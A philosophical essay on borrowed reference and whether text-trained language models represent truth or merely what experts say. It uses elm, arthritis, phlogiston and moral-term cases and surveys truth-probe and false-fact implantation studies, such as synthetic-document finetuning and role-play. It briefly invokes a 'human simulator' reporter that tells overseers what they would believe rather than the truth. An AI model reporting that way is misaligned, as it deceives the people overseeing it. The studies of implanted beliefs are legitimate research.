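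For borrowed words, truth and human belief come close together. In *The Components of Content*, Chalmers applies his account to thoughts and treats Burge's patient, whom he calls Bert, as having a deferential concept. What Bert's concept applies to depends on how his community uses "arthritis". He should give up the idea that arthritis occurs in the thigh if he learns that they use the word only for a disease of the joints, and keep the idea if he learns that they use it more widely. His double in Burge's other community should reason in the same way, so the two have something in common even though their beliefs are about different conditions. Similarly, Putnam's concept of an elm picks out roughly whatever the people around him call "elm".

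This account of borrowed reference is the most favourable to dissolving the contrast between truth and human belief, because it makes people's usage part of the content of the thinker's own state. If representing elms through what people call them amounted to representing people's verdicts, it should do so on this account.

### One tree in three worlds

Consider a single tree, which belongs to a species U in all three of the following worlds.

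- In W1, "elm" means U, and the experts judge the tree correctly.
- In W2, "elm" means another species. The experts judge the tree correctly and call it something else.
- In W3, "elm" means U, but the experts mistake this tree for one of another species.

Suppose also that people in each world have noticed the tree and believe what their experts say about it.

| Content | W1 | W2 | W3 |
|---|---|---|---|
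| "This is an elm", judged by W1's usage throughout | True | True | True |
| "This is an elm", judged by each world's own usage | True | False | True |
| "Experts would call this an elm" | True | False | False |
| "People believe this is an elm", with "elm" in W1's sense | True | True | False |

The top row is the ordinary content of the sentence for speakers in W1, which is true in every world because the tree's species never changes. The next row is the diagonal proposition. It has the same values as "experts would call this an elm" in W1 and W2, where only the meaning of the word varies, but a different value in W3, where the experts make a mistake. The last row differs from the expert row in W2, where people know that the tree is a U but have another word for it.

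So even the diagonal proposition, which allows the meaning of "elm" to vary with people's usage, differs in content from a prediction of what experts would say. It requires the sentence "this is an elm" to be true as people use it, but doesn't require anyone to accept it. Chalmers's method gives the same result. Someone who accepted a full description of W3 would learn that people there reserve "elm" for species U, that this tree is a U, and that the botanists have mistaken it for something else. She should conclude that it is an elm, because she relies on the experts' usage to find out what elms are but on facts about the tree to find out whether it is one.

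The best-known externalist thought experiments, such as Burge's with "arthritis" and Putnam's with "elm", are like the comparison between W1 and W2, because the second community uses the word differently without making a mistake. These cases support the claim that what a speaker is talking about depends on other people, but not the claim that other people are right about it, because the cases don't vary whether people are right.

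A defender of dissolution might deny that W3 is possible, on the grounds that the experts' use of "elm" is just the sum of their verdicts. If they refuse to apply the word to this tree, it would then not be an elm as they use the word. But experts don't treat their verdicts this way. Suppose a botanist says that the tree isn't an elm, looks at the leaves again, and says that it is. If each verdict helped to define the word, she would have been right both times and would have changed its meaning in between. She would instead say that she had made a mistake. What "elm" means in W3 must therefore depend on something more stable than her verdict on one tree, such as her criteria or the trees that she and others recognise easily. This reply is strongest when mistakes are isolated. If experts refused to apply "elm" to most trees of species U for a long time, W3 would gradually turn into W2.

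### The doctor's word and the doctor's diagnosis

*Deferential Concepts* (Recanati, 2000) gives a more detailed account of how a thought can rely on other people's words without being about words. It considers a version of Burge's patient who has no idea what arthritis is. Her doctor says "You have arthritis", and she tells her husband "I have arthritis". Keith Donnellan had suggested that such a person does not really believe that she has arthritis, only that she has an ailment called "arthritis". On this view, her belief is metalinguistic even though the sentence she utters is not.

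Recanati disagrees. He distinguishes the content of an expression from its character, the rule that determines its content in a given situation. The word "I" has a rule that mentions speaking, since it refers to whoever is speaking. But a person who says "I am hungry" is talking about herself and not about the word "I". Recanati proposes that a mental *deferential operator* works in a similar way. Applied to a word s, it forms a concept

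Rₓ(s),

whose content is whatever s means for some other user x, who may be a person or a whole community. The patient's concept is R_doctor("arthritis"). Its rule mentions the doctor and his word, but its content is arthritis, so she and the doctor believe the same thing. He adds that a metalinguistic content would be about the wrong trees in some possible worlds. If people had called beeches "elms", the description "the tree called an elm" would have applied to beeches, whereas elms would still have been elms.

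If this is right, premise 4 of the argument for dissolution is well supported. A representation can refer to elms by way of what other people call "elm" and still be about elms. But the operator takes only a word's meaning from the other person, not that person's judgments about what the word applies to. Suppose the doctor misreads an X-ray and diagnoses arthritis when his patient has an inflamed tendon. "Arthritis" still means arthritis for him, so R_doctor("arthritis") still has arthritis as its content, and her belief that she has arthritis is false because his diagnosis is false. Donnellan's phrase "an ailment called 'arthritis'" has the same two readings as "what competent speakers call 'elm'". The doctor has applied the word to her ailment, but her ailment is not of the kind that his word stands for.

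Andrew Woodfield accepted that the operator exists but thought it explained only unusual cases, in which a person consciously uses a word she doesn't understand. One of his examples is a diner who cannot read Czech and orders "kachna", which turns out to be duck. People who half understand a word are not usually doing this. Woodfield also pointed out that understanding comes by degrees. The operator, like a pair of quotation marks, is either applied to a word or not. A learner would therefore have to switch from one mental symbol to another at some point, and no such switch seems to occur.

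Recanati grants both points and changes his account. He first considers letting the deferential interpretation apply by default whenever a thinker uses a word she cannot interpret. He rejects this because it would allow a meaningless symbol into a thought, and he holds that every part of a thought must have at least a character. He concludes that a public word is a deferential concept as soon as someone learns it. Understanding then grows as this concept merges with others, such as one the learner forms by looking at elms. He admits he doesn't know how the merging works, but thinks it can be gradual.

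Woodfield's criticism seems correct, and the revised account is more useful for a text-trained model. Training adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps, and it is hard to see which step would put quotation marks around a word or remove them. It is easier to suppose that a model starts with little more than the word and adds connections to it. The revision leaves the argument about truth unchanged, since the content still comes from what the word means for others, not from what they say about a particular case.

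Recanati also defends what he calls the Groundedness Thesis, that deference has to end somewhere. If everyone used "elm" deferentially, the word would not stand for any tree. Woodfield rejected this too, because people sometimes defer to others who defer in turn, with no clear stopping point. Recanati answers that in those cases the content of a person's words doesn't depend on someone else. If he is right, the contrast between truth and human belief can't dissolve for everyone. A botanist examining a leaf cannot just be working out what botanists would say, because if they all did that, none of them would have an answer to give.

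Schroeter and Schroeter would object to both Recanati and Chalmers. On their preferred account, people share the concept of an elm partly because their thoughts are causally and historically linked. Those links help make it the concept it is, and a criterion that mentions experts isn't needed for this. Premise 1 would then misdescribe how most people think of elms. But this doesn't help the argument for dissolution either, since a thought that doesn't mention experts is even less likely to have their verdicts as its content.

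### Ideal experts

We can repair the argument by replacing actual experts with ideal ones, who know all the relevant facts and reason perfectly. Chalmers's view would support this, since he thinks that a person who had enough information about the world, and could reflect on it without limit, could tell whether what she says is true. Ideal experts would recognise the tree in W3, so "ideal experts would call this an elm" would have the same truth values as the diagonal proposition in all three worlds.

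Appealing to ideal experts preserves the match between truth and expert belief, but it gives up most of the conclusion that the contrast between truth and human belief dissolves. Ideal experts identify a tree correctly because they have all the facts about it, so their verdict depends on its species, not the reverse. Their verdicts also aren't *human* beliefs in the ordinary sense. A text-trained model has learned from actual botanists, who make errors. To predict what an ideal botanist would say about a tree that actual botanists misjudge, the model would need information about the tree that the actual botanists' verdicts don't supply.

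### A thousand trees

The two kinds of model might differ little in practice. Suppose botanists judge whether each of 1,000 trees is an elm, and are wrong about 50. The *verdict model* perfectly predicts what the botanists would say, and the *species model* perfectly tracks which trees are elms. Both learned the word "elm" from text. When asked "Is this an elm?" about every tree, they give different answers only for the 50 that the botanists got wrong.

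| | Answers that match the botanists' | Answers that are true |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict model | 1,000 | 950 |
| Species model | 950 | 1,000 |

The models' answers differ on exactly the 50 trees that the botanists mislabelled. A comparison on ten trees picked at random would have about a 60% chance of showing no difference. Marking all their answers against the botanists' labels would give the verdict model a perfect score and the species model 95%.

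Suppose that everyone in the models' community had used "elm" for beeches. Both models would have learned to do the same, and their answers would still differ on any trees the botanists misclassified. Semantic deference explains equally well for both models why they use "elm" to refer to the same trees, so it can't be a reason to think that the verdict model's answers are as good as the species model's.

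The verdict model's 50 answers are wrong only because its word "elm" refers to elms. If its "elm" meant "tree that botanists would call an elm", all 1,000 of its answers would be true. Appealing to borrowed reference therefore works against dissolving the contrast between truth and human belief, because a stronger case that the model's word refers to elms is also a stronger case that those 50 answers are wrong.

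If models borrow reference, there is no longer reason to worry that a model trained on what people say can only talk about what people say. The verdict model's answers are about trees, and 95% of them are true. The remaining contrast is in whose errors a model repeats. When asked about one of the 50 trees, the verdict model repeats the botanists' mistake and the species model gives the true answer, although both understand "elm" to the same extent and mean the same thing by it.

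### Is the verdict model ever wrong?

An opponent can reply that the verdict model makes no mistakes, because it only predicts what botanists would say. The content of its states is therefore metalinguistic. For each tree, the model represents that botanists would or would not call it an elm, and it is right every time. On this reply, the model appears to make errors only because we read its answers as if a botanist had given them.

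The reply has some force when it concerns the model's internal states. Chalmers's method is to consider what a thinker would conclude from a full description of a world. Someone with a deferential concept of an elm should conclude that the tree in W3 is an elm. A pure predictor of verdicts would still treat it as a non-elm, even with full information about its species, because it only predicts what the botanists would say. By that standard, it represents botanists' behaviour but lacks a deferential concept of an elm. Those who think that a state's content depends on the function for which training selected it could reach the same conclusion.

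But the model answers in English sentences. If its words inherit their reference from the training text, "this is not an elm", said of an elm, is false whatever internal state produced it. Donnellan allowed for a similar gap between belief and sentence meaning when he held that the patient's belief was metalinguistic but her sentence had its usual meaning. Likewise, the human simulator in the vault example could be right about what the viewer believes and still answer "yes" falsely about the diamond.

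The reply would not help to dissolve the contrast even if it were also right about the words. It protects the verdict model from error by making the model's outputs about botanists instead of trees, and that distinction is the contrast the argument was supposed to remove. Anyone who claims that the contrast dissolves has to say either that the model's outputs are about elms and are wrong about some trees, or that they are not about elms.

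A real model that predicted the botanists perfectly might not be a pure predictor in the opponent's sense. Suppose the botanists judge by leaves alone and misjudge elms with unusual leaves. A model could then predict every verdict from the leaves, without representing the species of any tree. If the botanists sometimes also tested a tree's DNA, two trees with the same leaves could get different verdicts, and the model would need to keep track of each tree's species to predict them. It could then accurately represent one of the 50 trees as an elm and still answer, as the botanists would, that it was not.

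## Does a model's representation of truth follow the world or the text?

The verdict model and the species model are imaginary. One way to study real models is to hold the world fixed and change the text about it. Cakes bake at the same temperature whatever anyone writes, so if a model starts to represent a different temperature as correct after training on false documents, the text caused the change.

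### Truth probes

A truth probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to a model's activations. They give the model statements whose truth they know, such as "The capital of France is Rome", and record the activation vector h at the last token of each. They then choose weights w and a constant b so that the score

w · h + b

is high for true statements and low for false ones. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, called a truth direction, which researchers can use to score new statements. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) explains that they use the last token because by then the model has gathered information from the whole statement. To find out whether a direction is general, they check whether a probe fitted on one task still ranks true statements above false ones on another.

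Fitting a probe raises the same problem as training the reporter in the vault, because the statements that researchers label true are also ones that people accept. The probe may therefore be detecting whether a statement is true or whether people accept it.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows that a truth direction can develop from text alone. It suggests that false statements tend to occur near other false statements. In a collection of news articles, annotators marked as false about 2.1% of the event mentions they were certain about. If these were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be false about 0.044% of the time, but the actual figure was 0.09%. A model can therefore predict the rest of a passage better if it infers whether the passage is reliable.

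Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences containing two subjects, each followed by an attribute. With probability ρ both attributes were correct, and otherwise both were random. If there are very many possible attributes, knowing which type of sequence it is reading reduces a model's average prediction loss on the second attribute by

H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ).

The models first memorised each subject's usual attribute, and later developed a direction that separated correct sequences from random ones. A sequence counted as correct if its attribute was the one that most often followed the subject in training. Finding a truth direction in a model therefore doesn't show that the model tracks anything beyond what its training text usually says.

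### Implanting false facts

*Believe It or Not* implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each fact, the researchers wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true, and another model generated 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbook passages. They trained Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. For comparison, they tried persuasive prompts and a method that edits a model's parameters directly.

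Training on documents worked best. The models used the false facts in tasks that never mentioned them. For instance, one that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F took this into account when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The models also kept to most of the facts through a four-turn debate with another model, and when told that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. Prompted models gave similar answers at first but often abandoned them under pressure.

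The researchers then fitted a probe on unrelated general knowledge. After document training, the probe usually scored the implanted claim as true and the fact it replaced as false, except for the most blatant falsehoods. Prompting produced the same result, so a high score on this probe doesn't guarantee that a model will keep asserting a claim.

In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any direction that separated implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and tested each probe on a fact not used to fit it. The results depended on how plausible the falsehood was.

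| Type of falsehood | Example | Survived challenges? | Could the stricter probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually | No |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Usually | Yes |
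| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not | Yes |

A detectable difference does not necessarily mean the model disbelieves the claim. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the stricter probe seems to have relied partly on how normal a statement was. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that a model's activations are less biased towards the implanted subject when it is trained on fewer synthetic documents or when unrelated text is mixed in. Some of the difference may therefore come from the training method.

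In one transcript, a Qwen model trained on the cake documents included in its reasoning that 350°F is common advice, but still gave 450°F as the best temperature. A model that recorded only the most common view would not do this. But the model may have followed one group's view over another's, rather than distinguishing what people say from what is true, since a sample of the study's synthetic text presents 450°F as the temperature professional bakers use.

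### Four descriptions of the same people

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on four sets of 12,358 documents each about people who use AI assistants. The sets described the same tasks, jobs and settings but differed in the users' main motive: helping others, exploiting others, advancing their own legitimate goals, or just getting the task done.

The researchers fitted a truth direction on the original model, using statements about cities and translations from Spanish, and applied it unchanged to the four trained copies. In each copy, the claims from its own documents scored as more true than the claims from the other three sets. This held when they negated the claims. At most one of the four sets can be right about the main motive, so in at least three of the copies, a false claim scored highest.

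This happened even though the probe predated the false documents and so had not been fitted to their claims. The models also endorsed such claims when the documents were only a small part of the training data. When documents about exploitative users made up 1% of the training tokens and web text made up the rest, the model endorsed their picture of users 64.4% of the time, compared with 13.3% after training on web text alone.

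These results show that the truth direction follows the text where the text and the world differ. They don't show that the models' states are *about* the text, because a misinformed person's beliefs also follow what she has read. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* describes Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931, whose answers express doubt that there will be a second world war. Someone who had read nothing since 1930 might have the same doubt, and it would be about war rather than about what she had read.

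The models' behaviour might indicate what their states are about. In a game, each model could send up to $10 to another player, who received three times the amount and could return some of it. The model trained on exploitative users sent almost nothing to a person with a record of exploiting others, but about $7 to a random device with the same record. This looks like distrust of people, rather than knowledge of what is written about them. But the model's forecasts don't explain all its choices. When an AI user had a record of ten fair exchanges, this model forecast about the same return as the model trained on helpful users ($14.9 and $15.2), but it sent $3.7, while the other sent about $8.6. Training may have directly changed how the model treats people, as well as what it represents about them.

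### When a model plays Darwin

A model can also assert something because the character it is playing would. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play 15 historical characters, ten real people and five typical figures of an era. For each character, they wrote false statements that the character would have accepted, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, and other false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

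Sturgeon and colleagues compared prompting with several kinds of training, using a scale on which 0 is the average truth score of false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. Prompts alone made Llama 3.3 70B identify as the character in every test, but changed its truth scores little.

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defended the falsehood when challenged | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
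| On 300 answers given in character | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Deeper training in the character's outlook | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| On bad medical advice | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row concerns training on a narrow set of harmful answers, not role-play. Such training can make a model misbehave much more widely, and Sturgeon and colleagues tested a model trained this way on other falsehoods. The shift shown is for statements that deny or endorse historical atrocities.

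Prompting had only a small effect here, but in *Believe It or Not* prompts were enough to reverse the scores. The results may differ because the prompts in *Believe It or Not* argued for a particular false fact, whereas these described a character's identity, era and way of speaking.

The ordinary role-play results show that the truth direction does not simply indicate the model's next output, nor does it indicate what the character would say. Sturgeon and colleagues fitted a second direction that separated the falsehoods a character would accept from those the character would reject. It was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). The model therefore represents at least some people's beliefs separately from whatever the truth direction measures.

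But the truth direction could measure what informed people say today, because they also reject the aether. Sturgeon and colleagues warn that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. The scores were modestly related to behaviour. The models defended about 7% of statements that scored one standard deviation below average and 27% of those that scored one above.

### Why some falsehoods do not take hold

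A model may resist the inverse cube law because the law conflicts with much else it has learned about physics. This would suggest that the model checks new testimony against the rest of its information, which a model that only recorded verdicts would not do. But a model that only recorded verdicts could also resist a new claim if the old verdicts outnumbered it. *Believe It or Not* found that the probability a model gave a false claim before training predicted fairly well whether the model would adopt it, which fits either explanation.

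The model that learned the inverse cube law is not a good example of following either the world or the text. It used the law to solve physics problems, but called it false when researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated it. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) reports that a single number, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict the most capable models' answers to 16 prompts about the same case. It is hard to see how a single degree of belief could explain the inverse cube model's behaviour.

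Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for signs of doubt inside a model by decoding its middle layers into words and counting how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" came up while it processed a false claim. In models trained on documents about one false fact, these words still appeared for other falsehoods but not for that one, so training had not simply removed the models' reaction to falsehoods. But it also made them worse at telling real things from invented ones.

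A better test keeps the amount of false testimony about the same and changes what supports it. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, did this with false versions of 12 recent events. For one set of training answers, they told a model to assert the false outcome and never admit it was false. For the other, they gave the model a coherent story about what followed from that outcome. They removed these instructions before training, and both sets covered the same types of question at similar length.

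After training on the coherent story, most models scored the false version of the event as more true than the real one. Training on the bare assertions was less effective, even though those models also gave the false version in their answers. If only the number of assertions mattered, the two sets would have had the same effect, so this is some evidence that models respond to support for a claim as well as to its repetition. But the story also contained more false statements about related events, so a model that only recorded everything the text said could show the same difference.

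Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also found that different measures of belief can give conflicting results. After training on very wrong answers to mathematics problems, a model wrote wrong answers, and its truth probe barely separated them from right ones. Yet in multiple-choice questions, the same model still gave the right answers a higher probability.

### Equal numbers of right and wrong answers

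Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, removed the advantage of numbers altogether by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems. Each problem appeared exactly twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured the correct solution's share of the probability:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ)),

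where the sum covers every wrong solution that his error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score exactly 50%.

When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct solutions 59.0% of the time, though smaller models showed no preference for them. When the errors all followed one systematic false rule, the same model preferred the correct solutions 48.8% of the time, which is close to chance after allowing for the false solutions being slightly shorter. With a different false rule, which spoiled only the first multiplication in each solution, the correct solutions were preferred 55.6% of the time. Krestnikov could not explain the difference between the two rules, and his experiments did not support his original idea that models prefer whichever answers are easier to compress.

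The results for random errors are hard to explain if the model only recorded what was said, since right and wrong answers were equally common. But the model seems to have favoured consistency more than truth. Someone who knew a subject only from testimony might also miss a consistent falsehood, but in arithmetic she could check the multiplication. These models were too small to show much about whether current ones would check.

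### Separating verdicts from evidence

In the studies that implanted facts with synthetic documents, the documents stated a false claim and usually also gave reasons to accept it. We would therefore expect the same truth scores whether models represent what the text says or what is true, as judged from the evidence in the text.

An experiment could separate the two by varying verdicts and evidence independently. Suppose the training documents describe trees in an invented town. They report each tree's leaves and DNA, and also what the town's botanists call it. Researchers could then apply a truth direction fitted beforehand to statements such as "The tree outside the library is an elm". The two readings would predict these scores:

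| Leaves and DNA indicate | Botanists call it | If the model represents what is said | If it represents what is so, on the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elm | Elm | True | True |
| Elm | Hornbeam | False | True |
| Hornbeam | Elm | True | False |
| Hornbeam | Hornbeam | False | False |

Scores that followed the leaves and DNA would favour the second reading. The case would be stronger if another direction in the same model followed the botanists' verdicts, because the model would then represent "this is an elm" separately from "experts would call this an elm". Scores that followed how often the documents repeated a verdict, regardless of the evidence, would favour the first reading.

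None of these studies has separated the readings in this way. The strongest support for the second reading comes from the advantage of a coherent story over bare assertion and from Krestnikov's results with random errors. The earlier experiment with reliable and unreliable tags also supports it, since the model learned more from definitions whose tag had been reliable. However, Kumar and colleagues mention work by Mayne and colleagues in which models adopted claims that the training documents marked as false. Neither a model that weighed evidence well nor one that accurately recorded what the documents said should do that.

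Even if the scores followed the leaves and DNA, the model might be representing what a careful botanist would conclude from the documents. To rule this out, researchers would need documents that support a true conclusion no botanist would draw from them.

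## What happens when the experts are wrong, divided or absent?

The botanists who misjudged 50 trees out of 1,000 knew what elms are but made mistakes about particular trees. Experts can also fail the people who rely on them in more serious ways. They may be wrong about a whole kind of thing, have a word for something that doesn't exist, or disagree with one another. Some words have no experts at all. In some of these cases the word keeps its reference, and only what people say with it is false. In others the word fails to refer, or its reference remains unsettled.

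| Problem | Example | Does the word refer? | Is what people say with it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The experts' account of a thing is wrong | "Atom", when chemists thought atoms had no parts | Yes | Partly |
| The thing does not exist | "Phlogiston" | No | Not when they describe the thing |
| There are no experts | "Tall" | Yes, with a blurred boundary | Usually |
| People dispute how to use the word | "Art", "good" | Philosophers disagree | Philosophers disagree |
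| The experts disagree about the facts | Whether arthritis spreads to the ligaments | Yes | On one side only |
| The experts use the word differently | Whether to call inflamed ligaments "arthritis" | Yes, but to different things | Possibly on both sides |

### Doubting that sofas are furniture

Burge's arthritis patient misunderstands a word that other people understand. In "Intellectual Norms and Foundations of Mind" (1986), by contrast, Burge described someone who fully understands a word but doubts what everybody says about the thing it stands for. In the example, as Sawyer (2003) sets it out in *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism*, a man called A can tell sofas from other things and has learned the usual truisms about them. He then begins to suspect that sofas are works of art or religious objects, and that people are wrong to think of them as furniture. He proposes reasonable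 tests of his theory and is willing to carry them out.

B has the same body and history as A, but he lives in a community where the things that look like sofas really are works of art or religious objects. Most would collapse if anyone sat on them, and everyone else knows what they are. Sawyer calls them "safos". B wrongly assumes that other people take safos for furniture, and he comes to doubt that they are furniture, just as A did about sofas.

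| | Belief about the objects | Belief about what other people think they are |
|---|---|---|
| A | False | True |
| B | True | False |

A and B are internally alike, so the difference between their thoughts must come from their surroundings. A also knows exactly what the people around him think sofas are but thinks they are mistaken, which shows how easily a belief about things can differ from a belief about what people say of them.

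They happen to be right and he is wrong. But his doubt makes sense, and Burge's explanation of why implies that the best speakers could be wrong too. They arrive at an account of a word by thinking about typical examples of what it applies to. For "sofa", they might agree that sofas are upholstered pieces of furniture for two or more people to sit on. On Burge's view, their agreement makes this a correct statement of what the word means in their language. But it is also a claim about the examples, and they may be wrong about those. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* traces several of his arguments to the idea that people can think about a kind of thing without knowing everything about its nature. This applies to experts too, even though they know more than other people.

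"Atom" is a real example. Many nineteenth-century chemists understood an atom to be a particle that nothing could divide. When physicists found that atoms have parts, they concluded that the old account was wrong, not that there were no atoms. A model trained only on the earlier chemists' writings would therefore inherit a word that refers to atoms, together with a false account of them. Its position would be like Luke's with "Peano", except that no speaker in its community would be better informed.

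### Speakers who know everything

Perhaps a model should represent how people would use a word if they were fully informed, instead of how they actually use it. Fully informed chemists would not have called atoms indivisible. Whether this proposal explains anything depends on what "fully informed" means.

If it means knowing all the facts, including whether atoms have parts, then these speakers are like the ideal botanists, whose verdicts follow the facts and so can't explain what makes a sentence true.

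A more careful version gives the speakers only a certain type of information, such as every measurement anyone could make, and they must draw the right conclusions from it themselves. Richard Boyd argues in *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988) that the reliability of any method of scientific reasoning depends on what else its users believe. Scientists use the theories they already accept to design experiments and to judge which new ideas are plausible, so their methods lead towards the truth only if those theories are roughly true. He thinks rational method in chemistry began in the seventeenth century, when people came to accept that matter consists of tiny particles. If he is right, speakers with perfect measurements but a hopeless theory might never find out what atoms are like. To guarantee that they would, we would have to give them approximately true theories to start with.

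Chalmers's ideal thinkers might not need such theories, but they do start from a correct description of the world. Both accounts therefore presuppose truth in describing their ideal speakers. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to explain truth by what speakers would say, though not for anyone who only wants to describe speakers who would get things right.

To predict what fully informed chemists would say, a model would have to work out for itself whether atoms have parts. A model that only extrapolated from actual chemists might instead represent what very thorough chemists with the same wrong theory would say, like the reporter in the vault example that simulates an extremely careful viewer.

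### Phlogiston

Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning materials give off a substance called phlogiston. No such substance exists, and things that burn in air combine with oxygen. A student could still learn the word from a professor in the normal way, rely on him for the details, accept his corrections and pass the word on, but the chain of speakers did not lead back to any phlogiston.

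It is unclear how to evaluate a sentence such as "charcoal contains phlogiston". The simplest answer is that it is false, because "phlogiston" applies to nothing. A philosophy blog post, *are there empty natural kind terms* (2008), argues that the word may instead be empty in the way that "Vulcan" is. Vulcan is a nonexistent planet that Le Verrier proposed to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit. On some theories of names, sentences about Vulcan are neither true nor false, because the name gives them nothing to be about. The post extends this to natural kinds using Kripke's account, on which a word for a natural kind stands for a property that its instances have essentially. Phlogiston has no instances, so nothing settles which property the word would stand for.

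Externalists have particular difficulty with empty natural kind terms, because the surroundings that should help give such a term its meaning contain nothing for it to apply to. Their example is Dry Earth, a planet whose inhabitants seem to see and drink a clear liquid they call "water", although there is no liquid there. *Empty natural kind terms and dry earth* (Besson, 2012) outlines different ways of giving such terms a meaning.

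It seems better to call the chemists' sentence false than to say it made no claim. "There is no phlogiston" is true, and the chemists who first said so were contradicting their colleagues, which they could hardly have done if their colleagues had made no claim. This is easiest to explain if people introduced "phlogiston" by a description, as Le Verrier did with "Neptune", and nothing fit the description they used for phlogiston, perhaps "the substance that burning things release".

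A model trained on these chemists' writings would acquire their word and their beliefs, but the word would still refer to nothing. The model might predict perfectly that they would call charcoal, for example, rich in phlogiston, but it would be false to say that charcoal or any other material is rich in phlogiston. The model's fluency would not reveal the problem, because the word's connections to "burning", "air" and "metal" are as orderly as those of a word that refers.

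A phrase can also refer to something real even if one of its words does not. Joseph Priestley produced oxygen and breathed some of it, but he called it "dephlogisticated air", meaning air without phlogiston, a substance that does not exist. When he reported how it felt to breathe, he was presumably talking about the gas in his lungs, even though his name for it rested on a false theory. A model that continued his report might likewise refer to oxygen by that name.

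### Nobody is the expert on "tall"

Cappelen and Deutsch point out that "tall" has no experts, but people can use the word without them. Gold has an inner structure that most people can't identify, whereas once someone knows a man's height and who he is being compared with, she has nothing more to discover about whether he is tall. He is tall if nearly all competent speakers with this information would call him tall.

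For this one step, what people would say does settle what is true, as it does for "rude". People can still be wrong about the height itself. A film actor's fans may all believe he is tall because directors film him from below, but they are all wrong if he is 165 centimetres.

Usage doesn't settle every case. If half of all speakers would call a man of a certain height tall and half would not, there may be no fact about whether he is. A model that has learned this usage might give "yes" and "no" equal probability when someone asks if the man is tall. Those probabilities reflect how people use the word, so more information would not help, and even fully informed speakers would have no answer. If the model gave the same probabilities for whether a ring is gold, they would reflect ignorance, and a laboratory test could settle the matter.

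Having experts does not guarantee that a term has a sharp boundary either. Boyd's example is "healthy". Medical theory can settle some difficult cases, sometimes in surprising ways, but he thinks only a highly artificial definition could settle nearly all of them.

### Disputes about art

For other words, many people claim expertise but they don't agree about who is right. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) observes that people who disagree about whether a picture is painted in oils or tempera assume that they agree on how to use those terms, whereas people who argue about whether it is a work of art may not agree on how to use "art". He thought that for certain concepts such arguments never end. He also thought that the rival users of such a concept derive it from an original example whose authority they all accept. This is a little like the chain that connects a name's users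 to its bearer, except that these users disagree about how to continue from the original example.

A cook and a botanist can agree that strawberries are berries in one sense and not in another. But two critics who disagree about whether a urinal in a gallery is art will not usually settle for two senses of "art", because each thinks the other is wrong.

When art critics disagree about what counts as art, a model trained on their writings learns conflicting uses of the word. If it applied "art" as most of them do, its usage would favour the majority's view. It can reproduce the examples they agree on and the arguments they use without favouring any view, but deferring to their use of the word does not establish which arguments are good or whether the dispute has a right answer.

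### Does "good" work like "water"?

Moral words raise the same problem and directly challenge the idea of borrowed reference. Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Some, including Boyd, extend Putnam's treatment of "water" to "good". They think "good" refers to a natural property, which people can talk about for centuries before they know much about it.

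In the early 1990s Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons answered with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. Väyrynen's *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* describes a version in which people on Earth apply "good" to whatever produces the most happiness, while people on Moral Twin Earth apply it to actions they could will as a universal law. Both groups use the word to decide what to do and to praise and blame one another. If "good" refers to whatever property governs its use, it refers to different properties on the two planets. Suppose an Earthling says killing one innocent person to save many would be good, and a Twin Earthling says it would not be. Both could then be right, as the two Oscars can be when they apply "water" to different liquids. Horgan and Timmons expect us to judge instead that the two speakers really disagree.

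Some philosophers imagine another planet where people apply moral words by different criteria than we do. They conclude that the meaning of a moral word depends on its role in guiding action, not on what causes people to apply it. According to Sayre-McCord's *'Good' On Twin Earth* (1997), they use this to defend noncognitivism, the view that moral words do not contribute to describing facts but have some other role, such as expressing attitudes. If noncognitivism is right, "good" has no referent for a model to inherit. Sayre-McCord adds that such examples don't require another planet, since communities on Earth already apply moral words by different criteria. A large collection of web pages will contain text from many of these communities.

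Boyd's own theory requires more than a causal link. Roughly, a term *t* refers to a kind *k* if causal processes tend, over time, to make what people say using *t* approximately true of *k*. Boyd counts deference to experts among these processes, along with methods for recognising easy cases and the passing on of roughly true beliefs. He proposes that goodness is a group of things that satisfy important human needs, such as friendship, cooperation and control over one's life. These things tend to support one another, and practices such as democracy and mutual respect help keep them together. People learn from experience what belongs in the group. He thinks, for instance, that they needed the insights of the first democracies to see how morally peculiar slavery was.

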